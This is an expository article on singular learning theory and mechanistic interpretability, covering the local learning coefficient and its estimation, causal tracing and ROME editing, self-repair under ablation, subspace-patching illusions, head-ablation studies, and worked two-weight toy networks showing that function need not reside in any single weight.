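# Singular learning theory and the problem of locating behaviour in neural networks

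## What singular learning theory measures and what it means to locate a behaviour

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes learning in models where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The classical theorems of statistics don't cover these models, which include neural networks. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over some twenty years with students and collaborators. Since about 2020, a group around the mathematician Daniel Murfet in Melbourne has applied it to neural networks, at first to understand training and later to study what training produces inside a network.

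That later aim overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal workings. Researchers in that field usually try to locate a behaviour, which means assigning it to a particular part of the network, but often no part is dedicated to it. Singular learning theory starts instead from how a network's errors grow as its weights move, many at a time, away from their trained values. Its mathematics doesn't require dividing the network into parts first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists singular learning theory as one of several routes to a theory of how networks learn, with different tools from the others.

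### Weights, activations and components

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights gradually to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the data. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations, the values the network calculates along the way, vary with the input. A neuron is a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the result as its activation. Neurons that work side by side form a layer.

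Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after the layer and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. The attention term is itself a sum over several attention heads, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that transforms the stream at each position separately. Since every layer only adds, the final stream is a sum with one term for each head and each MLP, plus the starting values. That makes it natural to look for the job that each term does. The weights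 of one head, or of one MLP, are the usual choice of component, though any subset of the weights can serve as one.

### What "this head does X" asserts

Suppose someone reports that a certain head matches closing brackets to opening ones. This implies that the network's bracket matching depends on the head and that the head handles information about brackets in particular. Readers will probably also take it to mean that the rest of the network does not do the same job. These three claims need different evidence.

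The common test is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and seeing how the predictions change. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes several replacements, including zero, the average output over many inputs, and the original output with some of its directions removed. Replacing a head's output with zero shows how far the prediction depends on the head, but not whether that dependence has anything to do with brackets. To test that, an experimenter can remove only the directions that carry a bracket variable, such as the current nesting depth, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

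A small effect is also ambiguous. Some networks have backup heads that compensate when another head is removed, so removing one head at a time has little effect. The size of an effect also depends on which replacement value the experimenter uses, which components they remove together, and how they score the output. Even a positive result can be incomplete. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an MLP retrieves a fact about Paris, and an experiment can establish that this route matters without finding the other routes to the same answer.

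For these reasons, a serious claim usually concerns a circuit, which is a set of components together with the quantities they compute and pass on. Describing a circuit still requires choosing its components. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: decompose the network, describe the pieces, and validate the descriptions. They argue that the obvious components, neurons, heads and layers, are poor choices for the first step because single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span more than one layer.

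### Shared neurons and slack weights

Two separate facts lie behind this difficulty, and they are easy to run together. One is about activations and the other about weights.

Early researchers hoped to find one concept per neuron. Many neurons turned out to respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. More directions than dimensions cannot all lie at right angles to one another, but in a space with many dimensions, very many can come close. For example, if three concepts lie at 120 degrees to one another in the plane of two neurons, with one concept along the first neuron's axis, then the first neuron responds to all three concepts and the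 second to two.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. The methods that extract interpretable directions from activations can also find such directions when there is no superposition.

Degeneracy is freedom to change a network's weights without changing its loss, or its function, to some stated precision. The simplest example involves a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. If you double all the weights going into the neuron and halve the weights coming out, the network computes exactly what it did before. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a conversation with Filan, Murfet called these generic symmetries boring because they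 come with the architecture and are visible without training. He is more interested in degeneracy that varies from one solution to another. At some settings, the weights can move freely in either of two directions, though not both at once, and at other settings they can move freely in only one of those directions.

Degeneracy in a network's weights does not imply that its concepts are spread over many neurons, nor the reverse. A network with one concept per neuron would still allow its weights to be rescaled without changing its output. In linear regression with no redundant inputs, the data determine every coefficient uniquely, so there is no degeneracy, yet the quantity of interest may be spread over every input. Evidence that many neurons share a concept is therefore not evidence about degeneracy, which the theory's learning coefficient measures.

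### Singular models and the volume law

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular.

The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the predictions change in each direction of weight space. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the weights move from w₀ by a small displacement u, the divergence between the old and new predictions is ½uᵀFu to second order, where F is the Fisher matrix at w₀. If this expression is zero for some direction, the predictions may change only at a higher order in that direction, or not at all. The matrix is positive definite when no such direction exists.

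Watanabe's theory uses volume to capture what the Fisher matrix misses. Let L(w) be the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, let w₀ be a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than L(w₀) + ε. In a regular model with d weights, the loss near w₀ exceeds L(w₀) by roughly a sum of d squares, in suitable coordinates. These settings therefore fill a ball of radius √ε. The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2).

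The general law, which covers singular models as well, is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

for some positive constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and when m is 1 the logarithm drops out. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1. Degeneracy lowers λ, so that a larger share of the nearby settings survives as the tolerance shrinks. If the loss depends on ten weights through a sum of only eight squares, in Murfet's example, λ is 4 and not 5. A direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes a quarter where an ordinary direction contributes a half. In such simple cases λ is a weighted count of the directions that the data pin down; where directions interact, finding it takes harder algebra.

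*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that two losses can be zero at exactly the same weights and still have different coefficients, because the volume depends on how steeply the loss rises near those weights. When m is 1 and the error is already small, the coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify weights with half the error.

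Watanabe's coefficient refers to the whole weight space. Lau and colleagues restricted the volume to a ball around one minimum and called the exponent there the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The LLC depends on the data distribution as well as the weights, and it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Older measures of flatness, which rely on second derivatives of the loss, lack this property because rescaling a ReLU neuron can change them without changing the function. Letting only one component's weights vary while all others stay frozen gives a refined LLC.

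### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly, so researchers sample from it. They use a probability distribution over weights, the local posterior, which favours low loss and stays near the trained weights w₀:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² )

Here Lₙ is the average loss on n training examples. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain the general form through physics. It is a Boltzmann distribution, the law for how often a warm system visits each of its states, with loss in the place of energy and β as the inverse temperature. The product nβ sets how heavily the distribution penalises loss. A large value confines the draws to very good settings and a small one lets them spread. Lau and colleagues take β = 1/log n, a choice that comes from Watanabe's work on model selection. The localisation strength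 γ acts like the stiffness of a spring between each draw and w₀. The estimate of the LLC is then

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀) )

where E is the average over the local posterior. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

The exponent λ can be recovered from an average loss. If we ignore the spring and the logarithmic factor, and assume that V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, then the amount of weight space at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by e^(−nβε), which gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

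The spring changes this. For a purely quadratic loss, a formula from Ji and colleagues implies that a direction with curvature μ adds ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ) to the estimate. A direction much stiffer than γ/(nβ) adds about ½, and one much softer adds almost nothing. In practice, the estimate counts constrained directions at a resolution the experimenter chooses.

To draw from the local posterior, researchers use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added:

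1. Start at the trained weights w₀.
2. Pick a small random batch of data and compute the gradient of the loss on it.
3. Take a small step that combines a push down the gradient, in proportion to nβ, a pull back towards w₀, in proportion to γ, and random Gaussian noise.
4. Repeat for thousands of steps and record the loss at each.
5. Discard the early steps, before the recorded loss levels off, and average the rest.

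The estimate is sensitive to the sampler's settings. If the step size is too small, the sampler fails to explore and the estimate is too low, and if it is too large, sampling becomes unstable. If γ is too large, the draws reflect the spring more than the loss. The estimate can also be negative if the sampler reaches a point with lower loss than w₀. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the version with a spring converges to the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ. They found that the estimates were close to the true values in deep linear networks, where the LLC can be computed exactly using algebra.

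### Theorem and hypothesis

What Watanabe proved concerns Bayesian learning, in which one begins with a probability distribution over all weight settings and updates it as data arrive. The result is about free energy, the negative logarithm of the weight that the updated distribution gives to a region before normalisation. For a region around a minimum w₀, as the number of examples n grows,

Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + terms that stay bounded

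A region with lower free energy has more of the probability, so if two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ has more. When their losses differ, the solution with more probability can change with the number of data points, n. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 higher than solution B and a λ lower by 10. Counting only the two leading terms of the free energy, A has more probability until n reaches about 117,000, after which B has more. λ also affects generalisation. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, explains that the classical formula for error on new data penalises a model for its number of parameters, and that singular learning theory replaces that number with a measure of degeneracy. This would help explain why very large networks do not overfit as badly as the classical formula implies.

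These theorems concern the limit of large n and assume certain conditions, one of which is that all the best weight settings in the region give the same predictions. This holds automatically if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the conditions are for real data. Engineers also train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which follows a single path through weight space, rather than by Bayesian updating. Hoogland treats the Bayesian process as an idealised model of that path and relies on experiments to test whether its predictions hold for networks trained this way. Murfet told Filan that no rigorous argument yet justifies the step from Bayesian updating to stochastic gradient descent.

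The interpretability programme adds the claim that a network's internal structure is encoded in the shape of the loss near its trained weights. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) calls the outlook behind this claim structural Bayesianism. The reasoning is that some changes to an algorithm leave its output the same, and others do so if a second change elsewhere compensates. Each such trade-off appears as a flat direction of the loss, so the pattern of flat directions should reflect which parts of the algorithm work together. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) states the idea for neural networks as the hypothesis that averages over the local posterior should carry information about structures such as circuits.

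For neural networks, this attractive argument remains a hypothesis, and the case for it has to come from experiments. Murfet and Troiani's results are for Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, and even there the geometry depends on how one encodes the machine. They say that most ways of turning a program into a smooth family would show no deep relation between geometry and structure, and they leave open whether everything in the geometry has a computational meaning. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues, including Hoogland and Murfet, still listed singular learning theory among the theories that had either yielded nothing easy to use for interpretability or had not been successfully linked to it.

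A low LLC does not show that a network's structure is distributed, meaning that many neurons, weights or components carry it jointly and none suffices alone. A network that uses only one neuron and leaves a thousand idle has a very low LLC for its size. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with a single weight w that blends two functions, f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x). If f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table, the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and the identity has an LLC of 1/2. The more complicated function has the lower LLC, yet it cannot be distributed across weights because the model has only one. The LLC measures how tightly the data constrain the weights in total, not where those constraints fall. Ji and colleagues also stress that geometry alone cannot identify the computation behind a change in the LLC.

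Locating a behaviour with the local learning coefficient (LLC) depends partly on which weights researchers choose to vary or remove, since a different grouping might give a different answer. It also depends on what they measure. The damage from an ablation, a refined LLC and the response to a shift in the data are different quantities, and a component can score high on one and low on another. Finally, the result needs support from evidence obtained without the measurement being tested. Ji and colleagues, for example, identified a circuit through interventions alone before they compared any geometry with it. Without such a check, a change in the LLC is a sign that something in the network has changed, but researchers can only guess what.

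## Facts and skills traced to particular layers and heads

Most attempts to locate behaviour in language models use ablation and similar interventions rather than singular learning theory. The best-known attempt, made in 2022, concerned facts. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must have something in its weights that links the two, and the researchers tried to find which layer holds that link.

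### Tracing a fact to a layer and editing it there

Their method, causal tracing, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It compares three runs of a model on one prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
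3. In the restored run, the subject stays noisy, but the experimenter puts one saved activation h back at a chosen layer and token and lets the rest of the calculation proceed.

If P, P\* and P\*(h) are the probabilities of the right answer in the three runs, the total effect of the noise is P − P\*, and the indirect effect of h is P\*(h) − P\*. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at 1.6. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J (6 billion weights).

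Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once the model reaches the end of its name. To test this they built an editing method, ROME, which treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP as a lookup table. A vector k stands for the subject, and a vector v is an output that makes the model give a new answer. The edit is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

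where C summarises the vectors that ordinary text produces at the same place, so that the edit disturbs other entries as little as possible. Multiplying out gives W′k = v, as intended. On a standard set of 10,000 questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, which already loosens the tie between "an edit works here" and "the fact was here".

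In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, fact by fact, whether tracing finds the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, measured each fact's tracing effect at several layers, and tried a ROME edit at the same layers. If tracing does find the best layer, a fact with a strong effect at some layer should be easier to change there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

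ROME alone may be a weak test of tracing, because it achieved more than 96% of the possible gain at every layer tried except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which nearly repeats the tracing experiment.

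Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, while editing shows where a change of weights can override the answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. The tracing results still hold as findings about activations, but the successful edit no longer confirms them. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* sets a stricter standard, under which an edit at the suspected place is good evidence only if the best possible edits elsewhere do worse.

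### Backup heads and self-repair

A study of one small grammatical task revealed a different weakness of ablation. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form a circuit that does this. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass on a signal that steers attention away from it, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers scored the model by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. It averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

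When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. Someone who saw only this ablation would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Removing either one changes nothing, so each appears to contribute nothing. If the model needed both, removing either would destroy the whole skill, and the separate effects would add up to 200%. Measuring each component's contribution properly would require removing components in combination, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. A search through some of these found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more or less than it hurt the full model, by as much as 3.09 of the original 3.56. The model evidently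 has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. Ji and colleagues found a similar redundancy in a group of first-layer heads in Pythia-1B.

Wang and colleagues suspected that networks have spare heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found that other layers compensate for a missing attention layer even in models trained without dropout.

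The general name for this is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it on ordinary text in several families of models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is the 0.3 that later parts of the network made up. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

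Some of this repair happens without another component taking over the removed head's role. Before the final output, a transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller size leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. If the correct token's logit is 15, a 2% increase adds 0.3, which hides more than half the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write and have less to cancel once the head is gone.

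The same kind of opposition occurs in GPT-2 small, where two "negative" heads push down the name that the name movers push up. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that when the name movers are removed, these two heads push less hard, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works like this. They asked four models, of 7 to 9 billion weights, whether statements were true or false, and first identified one or two "core" neurons in each that carry much of the verdict. Then, instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough and then jump. What they measured was close to a straight line,

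E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is a downstream unit's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 downstream units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight. It opposes the core all the time, and an ablation merely releases it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two others to within about 9% of its range. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach fitted the same law, all of them as counterweights.

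Self-repair by a counterweight therefore doesn't mean that the model holds a second copy of the skill, although the counterweight still makes the damage from an ablation smaller than the removed part's normal contribution. Rushing and Nanda had doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues offer this as one. Their evidence comes from the name task and one true/false task read at one token, and they chose units whose weights visibly favour words about truth, so it does not settle the matter for ordinary text.

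Compensation can also hide more in some models than in others. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed five induction heads from each of several models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict the token that followed it. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit they get from repeated text, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium.

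### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. The opposite error arises when researchers look inside a component for the exact direction in activation space that carries a concept, which superposition gives them reason to do. They run the model on two inputs and copy the activation from one run into the other, but only along one direction v:

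h_patched = h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh)·v

If the output changes as though the concept had changed, v seems to carry it.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using an example with three neurons. An input x produces the hidden activations (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1, which is x. Only the third neuron contributes to the output, because the first varies with the input but has a weight of zero, and the second has a nonzero weight but is dormant, meaning its activation is always zero.

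Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and the output to 2·1 + 1 = 3. The patch works perfectly, even though it doesn't change the third neuron, the only one that the network uses. The first neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the second neuron, which passes it to the output.

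Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. In the name task, the model has to represent which name came first, and earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. They searched that MLP with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. Patching along the resulting direction removed 46.7% of the difference between the two names' logits, while patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output should make no difference, but it reduced the effect to 13.5%. A direction trained on the residual stream passed this check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

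The finding could also explain the editing results. A patch along one direction adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by a value computed from the activation, and a ROME edit does almost the same thing by changing the weights. An edit can therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

Researchers still disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition also classes as illusions explanations that everyone would accept, and they attribute the real cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-neuron example gives the objection some support because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its hidden layer can make the suspect direction the working one. They reply that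 in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The conference version of their paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which Geiger co-authored, adds that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) addresses part of this disagreement by proving that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-neuron network, the suspect direction contributes +2, the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane −2, and the working neuron +2, while patching everything gives 2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has an opposing effect, so the larger effect does not show that the part isolates the concept more cleanly. The part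 that DAS finds often does have a larger effect than the whole, because the usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only that objective, training DAS to match the effect of the whole instead of maximising the effect, and this removed most of the excess at the point just before the output.

### Removing five heads

The evidence so far gives reason for doubt, but some skills do depend on remarkably few components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads behind four skills in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Choosing five heads out of 1,024 by testing them one at a time takes 5,120 evaluations. They instead switched off random sets of heads, between 1% and 5% at a time, and recorded the score for each set.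 One or two hundred of these evaluations were enough to estimate how much each head matters, using a regression that favours explanations with few heads.

They then zeroed the outputs of the top five heads. The table gives the range of average losses across the six models, in percentage points. General ability is the mean score on four benchmarks of reading, common sense and knowledge.

| Skill | Loss on the skill | Loss of general ability |
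|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths problems | 22.8 to 60.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Writing short programs | 6.9 to 49.0 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Producing swear words on request | 21.8 to 80.0 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

Removing the five chosen heads from the 8-billion-weight Llama lowered its score on the maths problems by 40.6 points, compared with about 6 for five random heads. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero gave a similar drop of 36.3 points. The maths problems require written working, while the general benchmarks are multiple-choice. Removing the chosen heads also lowered this model's score by 60 points on a multiple-choice arithmetic test, which suggests that they do more than help with long answers.

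In the smallest Llama, however, removing the heads chosen on maths problems lowered the arithmetic test score by only 2 points. Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their skills more, yet the smallest Llama lost 69% of its maths score and the 8-billion-weight one lost 52%. They also exclude a few "universal" heads whose removal damages nearly everything, so the small side effects in the table come only from removing other heads. The regression assumes that the effects of removing heads add up. Heads that back each other up break that assumption, so the method is best at finding skills that have no backup.

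It found no such heads for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Removing the top five heads lowered the biology score from 72.5% to 72.0%, and the chemistry and computer security scores by about 3 points each.

Other recent work also supports the view that behaviour is concentrated in a few components. By Ahmad and colleagues' measure, the one or two core neurons they identified carry 53% to 57% of a model's true/false verdict. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) examines whether removing a few heads can improve a skill, and proves for a simplified attention model that ordinary training can gather features that conflict with a task into one head.

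### Necessity and location

Bair and colleagues found that removing one first-layer head from the smallest Llama cuts its score on hazardous biology from 56.5% to 26.0%, when guessing would give 25%. The same ablation also reduces its score on a general knowledge test to the level of guessing, but hardly changes most other tasks. The head therefore seems to be involved in answering multiple-choice questions about knowledge on any subject, rather than in storing dangerous knowledge specifically.

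A component can also be necessary because it supplies something that another component uses. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that point out where an object is in a picture. The heads that matter most for locating the object are mostly different from those that matter most for naming it. Removing the naming heads still ruins the model's ability to locate the object, apparently because it has to identify an object before it can locate it. Other components do a general job that many tasks share. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that part of the name circuit in GPT-2 medium copies one item from a list of candidates and is not specific to names or grammar.

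Before saying that a skill is in one part of a model, one would want to know that the part can do the job without the rest. The five heads cannot. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads for a task and removed most of the others, the models did badly, and they call the heads necessary but not sufficient. The name circuit comes closer. Its 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's score when Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with averages. But those runs left every MLP in place, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

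These experiments show that removing a part destroys a skill, for a stated model, test and replacement value. They do not establish that the skill is located in that part. For example, two of the maths heads, in layers 15 and 16 of the 8-billion-weight Llama, account for about 35 of the points lost, and earlier work on arithmetic had already identified the same two. One attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. If removing them stops the numbers from reaching the part of the network that adds them, the network will fail at addition even if the adding happens elsewhere.

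## Tiny networks whose function belongs to no single weight

A reader can work out by hand what a network with two weights computes and how its loss varies, without sampling or ablations. Even in such a small network, the question of which weight holds the function often has no answer, or has one that changes even though the function stays the same.

In the examples below, the input x is a number whose square averages 1, the loss is the mean squared error, and K is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. The coefficient of a single weight is its refined LLC, with the other weight frozen. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduces the refined LLC and defines it by how much the volume of good settings, those with K below a tolerance ε, shrinks when ε is halved. If the volume shrinks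 by a factor of 2^λ in the limit of small ε, the coefficient is λ. For K = u², the good settings form an interval of length 2√ε. Halving ε divides the length by √2, so the coefficient is 1/2. If K does not depend on u, the volume stays the same and the coefficient is 0.

### Two weights that add

Suppose a network multiplies its input by u + v, the right answer is always 0, and the trained weights are (0, 0). Then K = (u + v)². With v frozen at 0, K is u², so u has a learning coefficient of 1/2. By symmetry, so does v.

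When both weights vary, the settings with K < ε form a diagonal strip, |u + v| < √ε. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length does not depend on ε, so its area shrinks as √ε and the pair has coefficient 1/2. The coefficients of the two individual weights add up to 1, twice the coefficient of the pair.

The data here constrain only the sum of the weights. If either weight is frozen, the other must satisfy that constraint alone, so measuring the weights separately counts it twice. By contrast, a network with two separate outputs, ux and vx, that should both be 0 has loss u² + v². Its good settings fill a disc of area πε, and the pair has coefficient 1, the sum of the weights' separate coefficients. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that when the loss is a sum of terms that involve separate sets of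 weights, the coefficients of those sets add.

For (u + v)², a change of coordinates makes the coefficients of the parts add up to that of the whole. Let s = u + v and d = u − v. Then K = s², so s has coefficient 1/2 and d has 0, which sum to the pair's coefficient of 1/2. The theorem on changes of coordinates in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) guarantees that the pair has the same coefficient in both coordinate systems, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the parts. The individual weights are only one choice of coordinates, and how the total divides among the parts depends on that choice.

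### Two weights that multiply

Now let the network multiply its input x by u and then by v, so that it outputs uvx. If the correct output is again 0, then K = (uv)², and every point on either axis of the (u, v) plane is a perfect solution.

At (0, 1), freezing v at 1 gives K = u², so u has coefficient 1/2. Freezing u at 0 gives K = 0 for every v, so v has coefficient 0. Only u is constrained at this point, and at (1, 0) only v is. Both networks output 0 for every input, so no test of their behaviour could tell them apart, but the refined LLC is positive for a different weight in each.

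At (0, 0), where the axes cross, each weight alone has coefficient 0, since freezing either one at 0 leaves the other free. The pair still has coefficient 1/2. Within the square where u and v run from −1 to 1, the area with K < ε is

V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

which has exponent 1/2 and multiplicity 2. For ε = 0.0001, the whole of each axis qualifies but only 5.6% of the square does. This time the parts add up to less than the whole.

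Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the two free directions at such a crossing interacting, because moving along one means the other is no longer free. The second derivatives all vanish at (0, 0), so they do not show this interaction, and counting curved directions gives the model an effective dimension of zero. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, calls this answer ridiculous, since the loss does vary nearby.

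Rotating the coordinates at the crossing gives yet another division. With s and d as before, uv = (s² − d²)/4, so K = (s² − d²)²/16. The loss rises as a fourth power along s alone, which gives a coefficient of 1/4, and the same is true of d. These coefficients add up to the correct value of 1/2, but K is not a sum of one term in s and one in d. Lin's rule would give a multiplicity of 1 for the sum of these two fourth-power terms, whereas the multiplicity of K is 2. Parts can therefore depend on each other even when their coefficients add up correctly.

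### The same function with its curvatures swapped

If the network stays the same but the right answer becomes x, then K = (uv − 1)², and the solutions lie on the curve uv = 1. Two of them are (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10).

At any solution, the second derivative of K is 2v² with respect to u and 2u² with respect to v. These are 0.02 and 200 at (10, 0.1), and 200 and 0.02 at (0.1, 10). Someone who ranked the weights by curvature would conclude that v matters 10,000 times as much as u in the first network and the reverse in the second, although both networks return x unchanged.

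*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proves the general version. Scaling one layer by α and the next by 1/α leaves the loss unchanged, and a suitable α makes the largest curvature arbitrarily large. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) uses the same two-weight network to show that the gradient's size also varies between weight settings that compute the same function.

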